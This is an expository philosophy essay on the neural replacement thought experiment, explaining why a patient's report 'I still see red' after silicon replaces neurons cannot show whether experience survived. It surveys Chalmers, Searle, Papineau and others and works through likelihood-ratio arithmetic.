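# What verbal reports can show about experience after neural replacement

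## What neural replacement preserves and what counts as a report

Neural replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces a person's neurons, a few at a time, with artificial parts that do the same work, until the person has a brain of silicon chips and behaves just as before. Philosophers use the case to ask what experience depends on. "Experience" here means what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel something. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, and they use the word "qualia" for its felt qualities, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache.

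The patient's verbal reports can't show whether her experience survived the replacement. Her answers come out of the same processing as the rest of her behaviour, and the surgeon has preserved that processing, so she will say "I still see red" whether or not she does. This limit on the evidence doesn't imply that she has lost her experience, or that the laws of nature allow anyone to lose experience in this way. A person who accepts the limit can still think, on other grounds, that her experience is sure to survive.

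### The procedure

David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a procedure that begins by replacing one neuron with a chip that performs the same local job. The surrounding cells still use electrical and chemical signals, so devices called transducers convert those signals into digital form for the chip. The chip computes on them, and devices called effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical output. The neighbouring cells therefore receive the same signals that the original neuron would have sent.

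The surgeon then replaces a neighboring neuron. The two chips don't need to convert signals into chemicals and back to communicate with each other, so the surgeon replaces the devices between them with an ordinary digital link. As the patch of chips grows, chemical signaling remains only along its edge, where chips meet living tissue. Once all the neurons have been replaced, the remaining interfaces are with the body, where transducers bring in signals from the senses and effectors drive the muscles. Chalmers adds that if glial cells, which support the neurons, turn out to do some of the brain's processing, the surgeon replaces them too.

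Neural replacement preserves the brain's pattern of cause and effect, in which each new part responds to the others as the part it replaced did. It does not preserve the cells, their metabolism or the chemicals that pass between them.

Nobody can perform this operation, and perhaps nobody ever will. Chalmers grants this, but he sees no reason to think that the laws of nature forbid it, and he cites artificial limbs as a modest beginning. A more serious doubt is whether a chip could do even one neuron's job, for instance because what neurons do is beyond computation. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for that. He adds that if it were true, there would be no silicon brain with the right pattern of cause and effect, and so no patient to consider. This is a fair defence of his general principle, which concerns only systems that share the pattern, but it would not help anyone who wanted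 to know about silicon in particular.

### Functional organisation

Chalmers calls the pattern functional organisation. He defines it by the number of components, the possible states of each component, and a set of rules. The rules specify how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those states. The definition does not specify what the components are made of.

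A very small system shows how this works. It has two components, A and B, each of which can be on or off, and it receives one outside signal. At each clock tick, A is on if the signal is present and B was off at the previous tick; otherwise A is off. B copies the state A had at the previous tick. The system gives an output whenever B is on. If both components start off and the signal stays on, A comes on, then B comes on, then A goes off, then B goes off, and the cycle repeats, so the output is on for two ticks and off for two. A pair of neurons could follow these rules, and so could two electrical relays or two people with flags.

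Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs when they share an organisation and are in corresponding states at the time. He needs the condition about states because his sleeping twin's brain might work by the same rules as his own, but the twin is certainly not having Chalmers's experiences.

A system has different organisations depending on how finely one divides it. The brain, for example, can be divided coarsely into two hemispheres or finely into billions of neurons. Philosophers call the fineness of the division its grain. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the person is disposed to say or do. He works at the level of single neurons, though he allows that a coarser grain might be enough.

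Matching every neuron is a much stronger condition than matching the person's outward behavior. A and B are two components with two states each, but a single dial with four positions, turning by suitable rules, could produce exactly the same blinking output in response to the same signal. An observer who saw only the signal and the output could not tell the two systems apart. Similarly, a machine might give all the same answers as a person through very different internal steps.

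The converse does hold, so if every chip matches its neuron, the person behaves the same way. Suppose that at some moment every chip is in the state that corresponds to its neuron's, and that the same light and sound reach the senses. Each chip follows its neuron's rule, so a moment later every chip is again in the corresponding state, and the same reasoning applies to every moment after that. Some of the chips drive the muscles of the mouth and throat, so the person says the same words.

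Real neurons may be partly random. If they are, a chip has to match a neuron's probability of firing, and the replacement preserves how likely the person is to say one thing rather than another. Whether or not neurons are random, a successful replacement leaves no sign in what the person says. If a patient began to hesitate over colour words when she would not have done so with her old neurons, her chips would not be doing what the neurons did, and the thought experiment would not apply to her.

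### From seeing red to saying so

Ordinary talk doesn't distinguish some of the steps between a person's experience and her words about it. Suppose she is looking at a ripe tomato. Her experience is the way the red looks to her. If someone asks about it, she attends to how things look and forms a view, a process philosophers call introspection. The view she forms, that she is having an experience of red, is a judgement. When she says "I see red", or nods or presses a button to mean the same thing, she gives a report.

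A report is observable, and a judgement is an internal state that leads to it. A report can fail to match the judgement, as when someone lies or picks the wrong word. The patient with the silicon brain does neither. Her report matches her judgement as well as it did before the replacement, so questioning her more closely about her sincerity would not help. The doubt is about whether her judgement matches her experience.

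All of this assumes what Chalmers calls a functional construal of judgement. On that account, to judge that one sees red is to be in a state that arises from introspection, supports further inferences and leads one to say "red" when asked. What the brain's parts do then determines the judgement, so a functional isomorph makes the same judgements as the original. One can dispute this account, but doing so would not help an examiner. Perhaps a real judgement about an experience requires the experience itself, and a patient who had lost hers would only be in a state that resembled judging. Whatever we call it, the same internal state would drive her speech and produce the same words.

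Neural replacement preserves reports by construction, and it also preserves judgements if the functional account of judgement is right. Whether it preserves experience depends on how one resolves a disagreement that predates the thought experiment.

### Functionalism and the biological view

Functionalism is the view that the right functional organisation is enough for experience. In its strongest versions, having an experience is the same thing as being in a certain functional state, so a functional isomorph without experience is a contradiction in terms or close to one. Chalmers defends a weaker view, which he calls organisational invariance. He holds that organisation and experience are distinct but that the laws of nature tie them together, so that in the actual world a functional isomorph of a conscious person always has the same experience as that person. Andreas Mogensen explains in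 *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this principle covers every world with our laws of nature, whatever the systems are made of.

Functionalists hold that any material can support experience if it performs the right functions, so they have to accept some strange candidates. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to carry out the functions of a brain, and John Searle suggested a system of water pipes. Both philosophers thought it absurd that such things should have experiences. Chalmers answers that it seems just as absurd that a mass of a hundred billion neurons should have them, and yet it does. His reply shows that a sense of absurdity is a poor guide here, since it would have misled us about our own brains, but it does not show that the pipes would feel anything.

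On the biological view, experience also depends on the living or chemical material that carries out the brain's functions. A silicon copy could then reproduce the whole organisation and still lack experience, or have experience of a different kind. Bradford Saad gives a precise version of this view in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*. His "biological requirement" is that being conscious "at least nomically requires having biological states", where "nomically" means as a matter of natural law.

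"Possible" has more than one sense in this debate. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is naturally possible, or in Chalmers's other terms empirically or nomologically possible, if it could happen under the laws that actually hold. A stone that floats upward when released is logically possible but naturally impossible. Many philosophers say the same of a being that duplicates a person atom for atom but has no experience. They find the idea coherent but do not doubt that any actual duplicate would be conscious.

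Chalmers allows that the idea of a silicon isomorph without experience is probably also coherent. With some further assumptions about possibility, that would refute the strongest versions of functionalism, which treat experience as nothing beyond function. It would not count against his own principle, just as, he says, the coherence of a world without relativity does not count against Einstein. Most of the argument over neural replacement is therefore about natural possibility, and showing only that a story about the patient is free of contradiction helps neither side.

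Organisational invariance and the biological requirement are both claims about natural law. They conflict only if something non-biological can have the same organisation as a conscious brain. If only living tissue could do what neurons do, both claims could be true, because every functional isomorph of a conscious person would be both conscious and alive. The thought experiment sets this possibility aside by stipulating that the chips do what neurons do.

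### Earlier versions of the scenario

One of the earliest versions of gradual neural replacement comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist who wanted to leave his body, not to pose a puzzle about colour experience. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he imagined a patient who lies awake while a surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that simulates the clump as a whole. Fine wires feed the program the same inputs the clump is getting. Tiny relays let the simulation take over from the tissue, and the patient works them with a button, pressing it, releasing it and pressing it again. "There should be no difference," Moravec writes. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next.

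Moravec's aim was practical. He expected machines to outpace human beings and wanted to give people a way to keep up. The benefits would include faster thought, backup copies and travel by radio signal. His procedure is looser than the one Chalmers later described. Each simulation has to match a clump of neurons only at its edges, and the surgeon sometimes merges several simulations into a single, more efficient program. The result could behave like the patient without matching her neuron for neuron.

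Two years later Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, used the scenario for a different purpose. Searle had just published his Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for shuffling symbols. Searle argued that the man understands none of it, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He held that programs lack the causal powers that let brains understand. Pylyshyn replied with a consequence he found astonishing. Suppose more and more of your brain cells were replaced with chips that kept each cell's inputs and outputs the same. On Searle's view, you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, but at some point your words would stop meaning anything to you and become noises that the circuits made you produce.

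Pylyshyn was writing about meaning, the capacity of words and thoughts to be about things, not about whether red would still look red. He noted in the same reply that theories of the mind as an information processor had largely set aside felt qualities. He did not believe the story he told, but offered it as a reason to reject a view that would allow it to be true. Still, his story already has the relevant structure, in which speech stays the same while something behind it is lost without any outward sign.

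The reply needs one qualification as an account of Searle. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he rejected both the claim that a computer cannot be conscious and the claim that only systems made of neurons can be. He argued that an artefact would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's to be conscious, and that running a program does not by itself supply them. A chip might have those powers, but on his view matching a neuron's inputs and outputs would not guarantee that it did.

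Steven Savitt returned to the subject in 1982, in a short comment on Searle's argument. He criticized Searle's answer to the "brain simulator" objection, which holds that a program that simulated a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron, would understand Chinese. In a 1985 paper, Tom Cuda used gradual replacement to argue more broadly against what he called neural chauvinism, the view that a mind requires neurons.

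Moravec returned to his operation in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) gives an adapted version, in which the surgeon works down through the brain layer by layer and there are two separate checks. First, the patient and surgeon compare the simulation's signals with those of the living tissue. A screen highlights any discrepancy, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the match is nearly perfect. The patient then uses the push-button to "test drive" the simulation, and should experience no difference. Moravec treats the button as further assurance. But a good simulation sends the same signals as the tissue did to the rest of the brain, including the parts that control the patient's mouth and thumb. If the match on the screen is close enough, the patient will therefore say that nothing has changed.

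## A replaced visual cortex and the report "I still see red"

Suppose a surgeon replaces a patient's visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that does much of the visual processing, with silicon chips that do exactly the same processing. She leaves the rest of his brain unchanged. When he looks at a ripe tomato and a doctor asks him what he sees, he says, "I still see red."

This patient still uses living brain tissue to understand the question, recall how red used to look and find his words. The chips also have less to do than in a full replacement. The visual cortex affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends, so the chips need only respond to the same inputs with the same signals at the same moments. Chips that matched the old tissue neuron for neuron would do this, but a less exact copy might too.

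After a stroke destroys the visual cortex, visual information is missing from the overall activity of the patient's brain, as Mogensen notes. But the chips keep supplying that information, so the patient who has them can name colours, catch a ball and read the doctor's badge.

### The argument in four steps

1. A report is a physical output of the patient's brain and body.
2. The replacement preserves all of the patient's physical outputs.
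3. So he will say "I still see red" whether his experience of red stayed or went.
4. So his saying it favours neither hypothesis.

Calling a report a physical output means that muscles produce it, nerve signals drive the muscles, and earlier physical events cause those signals. In *Theories of Consciousness*, Papineau states the general principle that prior physical causes fully determine physical effects such as behaviour, in so far as anything determines them. He calls this a "highly empirical" premise and says that informed scientific opinion did not regard the evidence for it as complete until some way into the twentieth century.

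The argument needs this premise to rule out the possibility that experience affects speech without going through the chips. Suppose experience were non-physical and could act on the brain directly. The patient's experience of red might then affect the neurons in his speech areas without sending anything through the visual cortex's outgoing fibres. If the experience vanished, that effect would vanish too, and he might say something new even though every chip worked correctly. Anyone who believes experience can act this way should reject the first premise.

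The argument is compatible with what most people would say, that they report seeing red because they see it. On a biological view, the experience of red might be a certain kind of activity in living tissue, and in an ordinary person that activity causes the signals that lead to the word "red". After the operation, the chips cause those signals instead, so the report can continue without its usual cause. Similarly, when a homeowner replaces a gas boiler with an electric one of the same power, the thermometer in the hall gives the same reading as before.

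Papineau's *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* reaches the same result by considering how scientists study experience. They look for a material property that is present whenever people report an experience, such as pain, and absent whenever people deny having it. This search will always leave more than one candidate. One might be a strictly physical property of human tissue, and another the structure that the tissue realises, which silicon could share. Ordinary people have both or neither, so separating them requires a subject with the structure but without the tissue.

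A silicon duplicate of a human being seems to be such a subject. But the researcher finds out whether a subject is in pain by asking, and Papineau points out that we already know the duplicate will say "I am in pain" when someone pricks it with a pin. If the researcher took this report at face value, they would be assuming that structure is what matters, which is what they were trying to find out.

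Papineau also describes a brain-damaged person, much like the patient here, with a silicon prosthesis in place of the brain's pain mechanisms. If someone pricks this person and asks whether it hurts, the answer will be "Yes" whether or not it does. In his colour version, the brain state that normally goes with red plays the structural role of the state that goes with green. If asked whether grass looks green, a person with this change will say it does, whichever colour the experience actually has. The argument therefore applies to changed experience as well as lost experience.

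What the patient with the silicon visual cortex would lose, if anything, is less obvious. Mogensen argues that a biological view need not imply that he would be blind with his hearing and touch intact. The view could hold that an experience is a single pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that the parts of the pattern are conscious only because they belong to it. After the visual neurons were replaced, the patient would then have his entire original experience if the whole pattern still counted as brain activity, and no experience at all otherwise. There might also be no clear answer about whether it counted. The four steps hold for any of these forms of loss, because the signals leaving the chips are the same in all of them. Below, "lost" means only that the experience of red has gone.

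### The arithmetic

The move from the third step to the fourth uses a standard rule about evidence. How far an observation favours one hypothesis over another depends on how probable the observation is on each. Dividing one of these probabilities by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds of loss after the report = odds of loss before × (probability of the report if lost ÷ probability of the report if kept)

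Suppose the doctor begins with even odds that the patient has lost his experience of red. The patient is certain to say "I still see red" whether or not he has lost it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of loss stays at 50%.

Reports from more patients don't help show whether the experience of red survives. Suppose that a silicon visual cortex removes the experience either from everyone who receives one or from no one. If a thousand patients have the operation, all of them will say that they still see red either way, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. More reports also don't help if some patients lose the experience and others keep it, because each patient's report leaves the odds for that patient unchanged.

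The report shouldn't change a doctor's estimate of the probability of loss, whatever that estimate was. A doctor who thought loss was 90% likely should still think so, and one who put it at 1% should stay at 1%. This holds even if patients don't always give the expected answer. Perhaps only 97 in 100 would, because patients are sometimes distracted or contrary. But exact replacement preserves distraction and contrariness too, so the figure is 97% on both hypotheses and the ratio is still 1.

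For comparison, suppose that a drug blinds half the people who take it. When a doctor shows them a tomato, everyone who can still see says that they see red. So do 5% of those who are blind, perhaps because they are confused. Out of 1,000 people who take the drug, 525 therefore say that they see red, and 25 of those, or about 4.8%, are blind. A doctor who hears "I still see red" from someone who took the drug should lower the probability that the person is blind from 50% to about 4.8%.

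Reports about the drug from several people are also stronger evidence than a report from one. Suppose the doctor wants to know whether a certain batch blinds everyone who takes it or no one, and again starts with even odds. Two people take it, and each independently reports seeing red. The probability of both reports is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, if the batch blinds everyone, and 1 if it blinds no one. The probability that it blinds everyone therefore falls from 50% to about 0.25%.

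"I still see red" is good evidence of sight when it comes from a patient who took the drug, because the drug blinds people by changing what the brain does. Most people it blinds can no longer tell red from green, and they say so. If this patient had gone blind, he would probably have said something else. The same report from the patient with the silicon visual cortex is no evidence that he still experiences red, because he would have said it even if he didn't.

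Chalmers agrees that the words are predictable. He imagines an experiment in which a silicon circuit takes over part of his own brain, and writes that there is "no point performing the experiment: we know what the result will be". He would report a constant shade of red. Yet he also says that the experiment would leave him more convinced that organisation determines experience, and that the evidence, though not proof, would be hard to dispute seriously. By the rule above, this is a mistake, because if he already knows that he will report a constant red whichever view is correct, the report gives him no reason to be more convinced. He may well become more convinced anyway, since the processing that the circuit preserves also produces a person's confidence.

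### Other kinds of behaviour

Responses less deliberate than speech would not reveal the loss either. If a doctor times the patient pressing a button whenever a red light comes on, he is as quick and accurate as before, because the chips send their signals at the same moments as the tissue did. He mixes the same paint when asked to paint the tomato. He sorts coloured tiles into the same order and makes the same mistakes with the difficult ones. His pupils and pulse respond as they used to.

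Putting the patient under oath would not make his report better evidence either, since nobody suspects him of lying. His decision to be truthful comes from the same preserved processing as his words.

A brain scan would show a change in the visual cortex, because chips don't draw on the blood supply as neurons do. The living parts of the brain would look normal, since they receive the same signals as before. But the doctors already know the chips are there. They want to know whether experience accompanies the chips, and the scan would look the same either way.

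The replacement also preserves the patient's later judgements. The next morning he remembers that the tomato looked red, compares it with a tomato he saw before the operation, and finds no difference. His brain formed the new memory from the chips' signals, which were the same signals the old tissue would have sent. For the same reason, putting the old tissue back and asking him what the silicon had been like would not show whether his experience had changed.

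The patient's lifetime of apparently accurate reports doesn't settle whether he still sees red, as a post on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga explains. One could hold that no rational person whose mind is working normally can be systematically wrong about his own experience. A narrower principle limits this claim to people who are, and always have been, made of ordinary human material. Every accurate report that anyone has given so far fits both principles. They differ only in whether they cover people with replaced parts, and those people would say exactly the same words whichever principle is true. So observing what such people do can't give us a reason to prefer the broader principle.

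### Whether the patient knows better than the doctors

The patient himself has the experience or lacks it, and he doesn't need to infer it from a report, as his examiners do. Whether this puts him in a better position than them to know if he has it depends on what introspection is.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, use a simple model to show why a person might not notice if replacing part of his visual cortex changed his experience. Suppose the brain has a module for introspection. To check on an experience, the module queries other regions, perhaps including parts of the visual cortex, and their replies help determine whether the person judges that anything has changed. If a chip replaces one of those regions and replies very much as the tissue would have, the module gets no sign of a change, so the person judges that there hasn't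 been one.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, applies the same model to a region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst. The person checks, finds that he is still thirsty and concludes that the feeling is as vivid as ever. As far as he can tell, he has introspected carefully and accurately. Schwitzgebel describes this result as a straightforward consequence of building chips that copy the inputs and outputs of neurons, without anyone having to design them to deceive the person.

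He admits that the model is greatly simplified and that real introspection is unlikely to look much like it. But however introspection works, if it gathers information about experience from elsewhere in the brain, it has to do so through signals, and the replacement visual cortex sends the same signals as the original. The patient is then in much the same position as the doctors. He gets his answer sooner and more privately, but it would be the same whether or not his experience had changed.

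Other philosophers hold what Udell and Schwitzgebel call containment views, on which a properly formed judgement about an experience includes the experience as a part. When someone attends to the look of the tomato and thinks, in effect, "I'm experiencing *this*", the look is part of the thought. On these views, if the patient's experience of red survived, his judgement contains it, and he has evidence that the doctors lack. If it did not survive, he goes through the same steps and says the same words without making a judgement of that kind.

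If containment views are right, the patient may be better placed, but only to learn that his experience survived. If it has gone, nothing will alert him to the loss. He also can't pass his evidence on, because a patient who lacked it would insist on his experience in the same tone and give the same reasons for trusting him. The likelihood ratio for the doctors is therefore 1 on either account of introspection. Vacchablogga makes a similar concession about evidence that only the patient has during the operation, and adds that the patient can't retain it afterwards, because his final judgements will be the same whatever he experienced.

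### When equivalence is something to discover

All of this assumes that the chips are exact replacements. A philosopher can stipulate this in a thought experiment, but engineers running a real trial would have to find out whether it was true. They could test the chips against tissue samples before the operation, but no test could cover every signal a visual cortex might receive. The patient's speech afterwards would also be part of the evidence about whether the chips worked.

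There are serious doubts about whether they would. Mogensen cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in connection with the hypothesis that only systems made of neurons, glia and similar cells could share the organisation of a conscious brain. According to Udell and Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Susan Schneider expects that silicon chips will never match the brain at the smallest scale, though whether they could match it at a coarser scale remains an open question.

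These doubts matter because some views predict that a patient who lost his experience would behave differently. If experience is non-physical and acts on the brain directly, removing it should disturb what the brain does. The same would be true if neurons had some special power necessary both for experience and for sending the right signals. On views like these, silicon that couldn't support experience couldn't fully do the job of a visual cortex either, so the patient would eventually say something unusual. If he never did, that would count against these views.

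These hypothetical numbers illustrate how much. Suppose a doctor starts out 50% confident that the operation preserves the patient's experience, 40% that it removes the experience without affecting his speech, and 10% that it removes the experience and noticeably changes his speech. The patient then speaks exactly as before.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of unchanged speech | Probability after |
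|---|---|---|---|
| Experience kept | 50% | 100% | about 56% |
| Experience lost, speech unchanged | 40% | 100% | about 44% |
| Experience lost, speech changed | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Unchanged speech rules out the last hypothesis, so the doctor divides the 50% she gave to "kept" by the 90% that remains and gets about 56%. The likelihood ratio gives the same figure. Unchanged speech has a probability of 1 if the patient kept his experience and 0.8 if he lost it, because silent loss makes up 40 of the 50 percentage points she gave to loss. The ratio is therefore 1.25, and because she started with even odds, the odds that he kept his experience are now 1.25 to 1, or about 56%.

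This is evidence, but only because it rules out the view that loss would change what the patient says. The odds of "kept" against "lost silently" are still 5 to 4, as they were before he spoke. If the three hypotheses concern silicon in general, more successful patients can't raise the doctor's probability for "kept" above 56%, because their unchanged speech has no remaining hypothesis to rule out.

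The size of the first step depends on how she divided her doubts between the two kinds of loss. If she had given 10% to silent loss and 40% to loss with changed speech, the same result would have raised "kept" from 50% to about 83%. A trial could therefore do a lot to reassure someone who mostly feared that silicon would fail to do the brain's work, but it should not reassure someone who expected silicon to do that work perfectly and feared that nobody would experience the red.

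The table makes changed speech look easier to interpret than it would be. Chips can fail because of something like a bad connection, so a patient who began to misname colours might have a faulty chip and otherwise normal experience. These faults don't affect the result for unchanged speech, as long as they are equally likely whether experience is kept or silently lost. If faults spoiled one trial in five on each of those hypotheses, the doctor would compare 40 with 32 instead of 50 with 40 and still get 56%.

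The doctor might also learn of the equivalence before the patient said anything. Suppose the engineers' tests left no one in doubt that the chips would send the right signals, and she accepted that these signals would determine what he said. She could then rule out changed speech before the operation and change her estimate to 56% at once. Hearing him say "I still see red" would not change it again, because she would be back in the case the philosophers stipulate.

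### Reasons that do not depend on the report

None of this shows that the patient has lost anything, or that the laws of nature allow such a loss. The doctor gave loss a 50% probability because she is uncertain what those laws are, and they may rule it out completely. If they do, the patient's report is true and always would have been, though we couldn't learn that from the report itself.

Arguments that don't rely on the patient's report might settle the question. Chalmers's main argument for organisational invariance is that it would be very strange for a rational person to be badly wrong about his own experience. This is a claim about what the laws of nature are likely to be, so it affects how probable invariance is before anyone has the operation. Simplicity could also affect that probability, since a law that ties experience to organisation alone is arguably simpler than one that ties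 it to materials as well. Vacchablogga observes that someone who finds this persuasive can use it to support functionalism directly, without bringing in the patient.

Philosophers also disagree about what remains unknown if none of these reasons is decisive. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) describes a position he calls phenomenal realism, which treats consciousness as something real that other terms don't capture. It allows that we might have all the relevant facts about how a being functions and still be unable to find out whether it is conscious. We might likewise be unable to find out whether the patient still experiences red. Papineau thinks there is no hidden fact of this kind. In his view, our concept of seeing red is too vague to determine whether it refers to a property of human tissue or to a structure that silicon can share. If he is right, "kept" and "lost"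 are not the only possibilities, and the doctor's question about the patient may have no definite answer.

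## Searle's patient, who goes blind and hears himself say he can see

John Searle imagined a patient who knows that he is going blind but can't tell anyone, because his voice keeps saying that he can see. By contrast, a patient with an exact silicon visual cortex would not notice if his experience of red had disappeared.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle (1992) imagines a patient who is slowly going blind because his brain is deteriorating. Doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex, and his vision returns to normal. The deterioration continues, so they keep adding chips until his whole brain is silicon. Searle describes three ways this could turn out, and he insists that readers imagine each one as if it were happening to them.

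### Three outcomes

In one outcome, the patient's mental life goes on exactly as before. The chips produce his thoughts, experiences and memories as well as his behaviour. Searle says nobody could rule this out by reflection alone, but he thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons.

In another outcome, the patient's experience shrinks while his behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his voice say, out of his control, "I see a red object in front of me." His experience eventually shrinks to nothing, and the people around him still think he is fine.

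In the last outcome, the patient keeps his whole mental life but gradually loses the ability to act on it, until he is completely paralysed. He hears the doctors say that the chips are maintaining his heartbeat and breathing, but that he is obviously brain dead and they might as well unplug the system. He wants to shout that he is still conscious. Searle points out that cutting the motor nerves would have the same effect without any chips. Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, can also leave people paralysed but fully conscious.

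### Behaviour and mind

Searle concludes that behaviour is not sufficient for a mind, since the blind patient's behaviour continues without the experience, and not necessary either, since the paralysed patient still has experiences but can't behave at all. Searle thinks many philosophers believe both that brains cause consciousness and that the concept of consciousness is somehow tied to outward behaviour. But the brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to move the body, so a system could have either without the other. He argues that anyone who accepts this has to give up the second belief.

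There are real people like the paralysed patient, so his case supports this conclusion well, but the blind patient's case supports it only if his story makes sense. A story that makes sense is enough to support a claim about concepts, but it doesn't show that the laws of nature allow anyone to go blind in this way. Someone who accepts organisational invariance can therefore agree with everything Searle concludes here.

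Searle later argued, in his exchange with Chalmers in The New York Review of Books, that the paralysed patients behave exactly like unconscious people and so have the same functional organisation, yet are conscious. Chalmers replied on his website that the two groups share only their behaviour, because much goes on in a paralysed person's brain that does not go on in an unconscious person's. He is right, and he also sets aside the paralysed silicon patient, whose chips have failed to reproduce the organisation of his brain.

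### No room for new beliefs

The blind patient is a more serious challenge to Chalmers. If he is possible, someone could lose his experience and have accurate beliefs about the loss, but be unable to express them. Chalmers quotes Searle's description and argues that this could not happen to a patient whose chips match his neurons.

His argument starts from the fact that the patient now believes he can't see, is amazed, and wants to cry out. Some process in the patient's brain must correspond to these new states, even if it doesn't affect his behaviour, unless thoughts can occur independently of the brain, which only a very strong form of dualism would allow.

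Suppose that the surgeon has replaced half of the patient's neurons. The remaining neurons receive the same signals from the chips as they would have received from the missing neurons, so they fire as they would have without the operation. Before the operation, this activity helped support the thought that there was something red in front of him, and nothing about it has changed that could turn that thought into horror. The chips do what the missing neurons did, and Searle surely doesn't want to say that the silicon is thinking the new thoughts. The only remaining explanation is what Chalmers calls a magical interaction between neurons and chips, which would have to produce amazement without changing any signal in the brain.

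When a person paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome wants to shout, her brain activity reflects the wish, but the signals fail in the nerves that lead to her muscles. A researcher who knew how to interpret the activity might discover what she wanted. In the patient with exact chips, the researcher would find no sign of his blindness or amazement, because his brain would be doing just what it would do if he were calmly looking at a tomato, and even his pulse would not quicken.

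Chalmers concedes that replacing neurons with silicon might just conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue. But he thinks it is much less plausible that the replacement would turn someone enjoying a basketball game into someone who believes he is trapped in a horror film. If it did, any rule by which physical states determined beliefs would have to be arbitrary, with the same organisation producing "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon.

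### Exact chips and rougher ones

This reply depends on the chips matching the neurons one for one, which Searle never says they do. He stipulates only that the patient's behaviour stays the same. To explain how that could happen, he supposes that consciousness depends on certain brain regions, perhaps the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. These regions decay, while the chips reproduce the inputs and outputs of the whole central nervous system. The chips could do that through internal steps quite different from the brain's.

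In that case, the patient's brain could produce the new thoughts. Suppose the chips take over the whole route from his eyes and ears to his mouth, bypassing a large area of living tissue. The tissue no longer receives visual signals or controls muscles, but it still receives sound and can still support thought. Its neurons now fire differently, and their activity could amount to a belief that he has gone blind and to horror at what his voice is saying. As the tissue decayed, his conscious life would shrink to nothing, as it does in Searle's story.

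This patient isn't a functional isomorph of his earlier self, so organisational invariance doesn't apply to him. Chalmers's reply therefore doesn't refute the story as Searle tells it. But Chalmers's opponents can't use the story against organisational invariance, because in the version where the patient could clearly know he is blind, his brain's organisation has changed. The doctors would still learn nothing from what he says, though a scan of the bypassed tissue might make them suspicious.

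### If beliefs depend on experience or biology

Searle himself replied that Chalmers begs the question. He distinguishes noticing as a conscious event from noticing as whatever functional process makes people act as though they had noticed something. Chips that exactly copy the neurons' function ensure that the patient doesn't notice his blindness in the functional sense, but this rules out conscious noticing only if the two always go together, which Searle says Chalmers had to prove. Chalmers responded that he had argued for this, not just assumed it, and that Searle's view still needs a bizarre law to connect physical states with the contents of beliefs. Searle's distinction is fair, but in the exchange he doesn't explain what in the brain would make the patient consciously notice anything.

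Searle could have made a better case from his own theory of belief. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), a review of a book by Chalmers, he holds that only systems capable of consciousness have any psychology, and that an unconscious belief counts as a belief because it could have been conscious. Paul Churchland, reviewing Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in the London Review of Books, explains that on this view a state that could never be conscious is only "as if" about something, in the way that a sunflower turning towards the sun only seems to want light.

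Suppose, then, that beliefs depend on experience and that silicon can't support experience. As chips replace the patient's neurons, the state that makes him say "I see a red object" stops being a belief. His beliefs can now change while his functional organisation stays the same, which is part of what Searle needs. But so far the patient has only lost beliefs. He can stop believing that he sees without coming to believe that he is blind, just as someone who has never wondered whether it is raining need not believe that it is dry. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) draw a similar distinction about another of Chalmers's thought experiments in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, where they point out that someone's experience can change without their experiencing the change.

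To explain the patient's horror, Searle would have to say that a change of material can add thoughts as well as remove them. He could say this because a mixture of neurons and chips differs biologically from a brain, so if beliefs depend directly on biology, the mixture might cause different beliefs. Searle also thinks that arguments about plausibility are irrelevant to the brute facts of biology, so he need not worry if the resulting law looks odd.

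But the patient's new belief would also have to be true, and it is hard to explain why he would come to believe that he was going blind just when he was. A stroke patient can realise that she is blind because the rest of her brain no longer receives visual signals, but exact chips would keep sending them. A change of material that altered his beliefs without altering any signals could as easily convince him that he had gone deaf.

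Searle might answer that the patient believes he is blind because he is blind, just as Searle holds that my being in pain explains my judgement that I am in pain. But Searle also holds that conscious states affect what people do. If the patient's horror affected his living neurons, they would fire differently and the match would no longer be exact. If it didn't, it would lack the influence Searle thinks conscious states normally have. Searle could accept this in such an abnormal brain, but his account of ordinary brains gives no reason to expect it.

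The story also requires the patient to lose only part of his experience, since he has to be blind and still hear the doctors' question. On the biological view that Mogensen describes, an experience is a single pattern of activity across the whole brain. If that view is right, there may be no stage at which the patient has lost his sight but is still conscious enough to be horrified.

### Who is speaking

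Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, questions whether the blind patient's case shows behaviour without a mind. Searle says the chips reproduce the patient's behaviour but leave out his conscious life. Dennett objects that this doesn't follow, because a new consciousness might be taking over the patient's body as he fades away, using his name, memories and skills. Searle has already allowed that a silicon consciousness is logically possible. If there is one here, "I see a red object in front of me" could be a true report by someone other than the person going blind.

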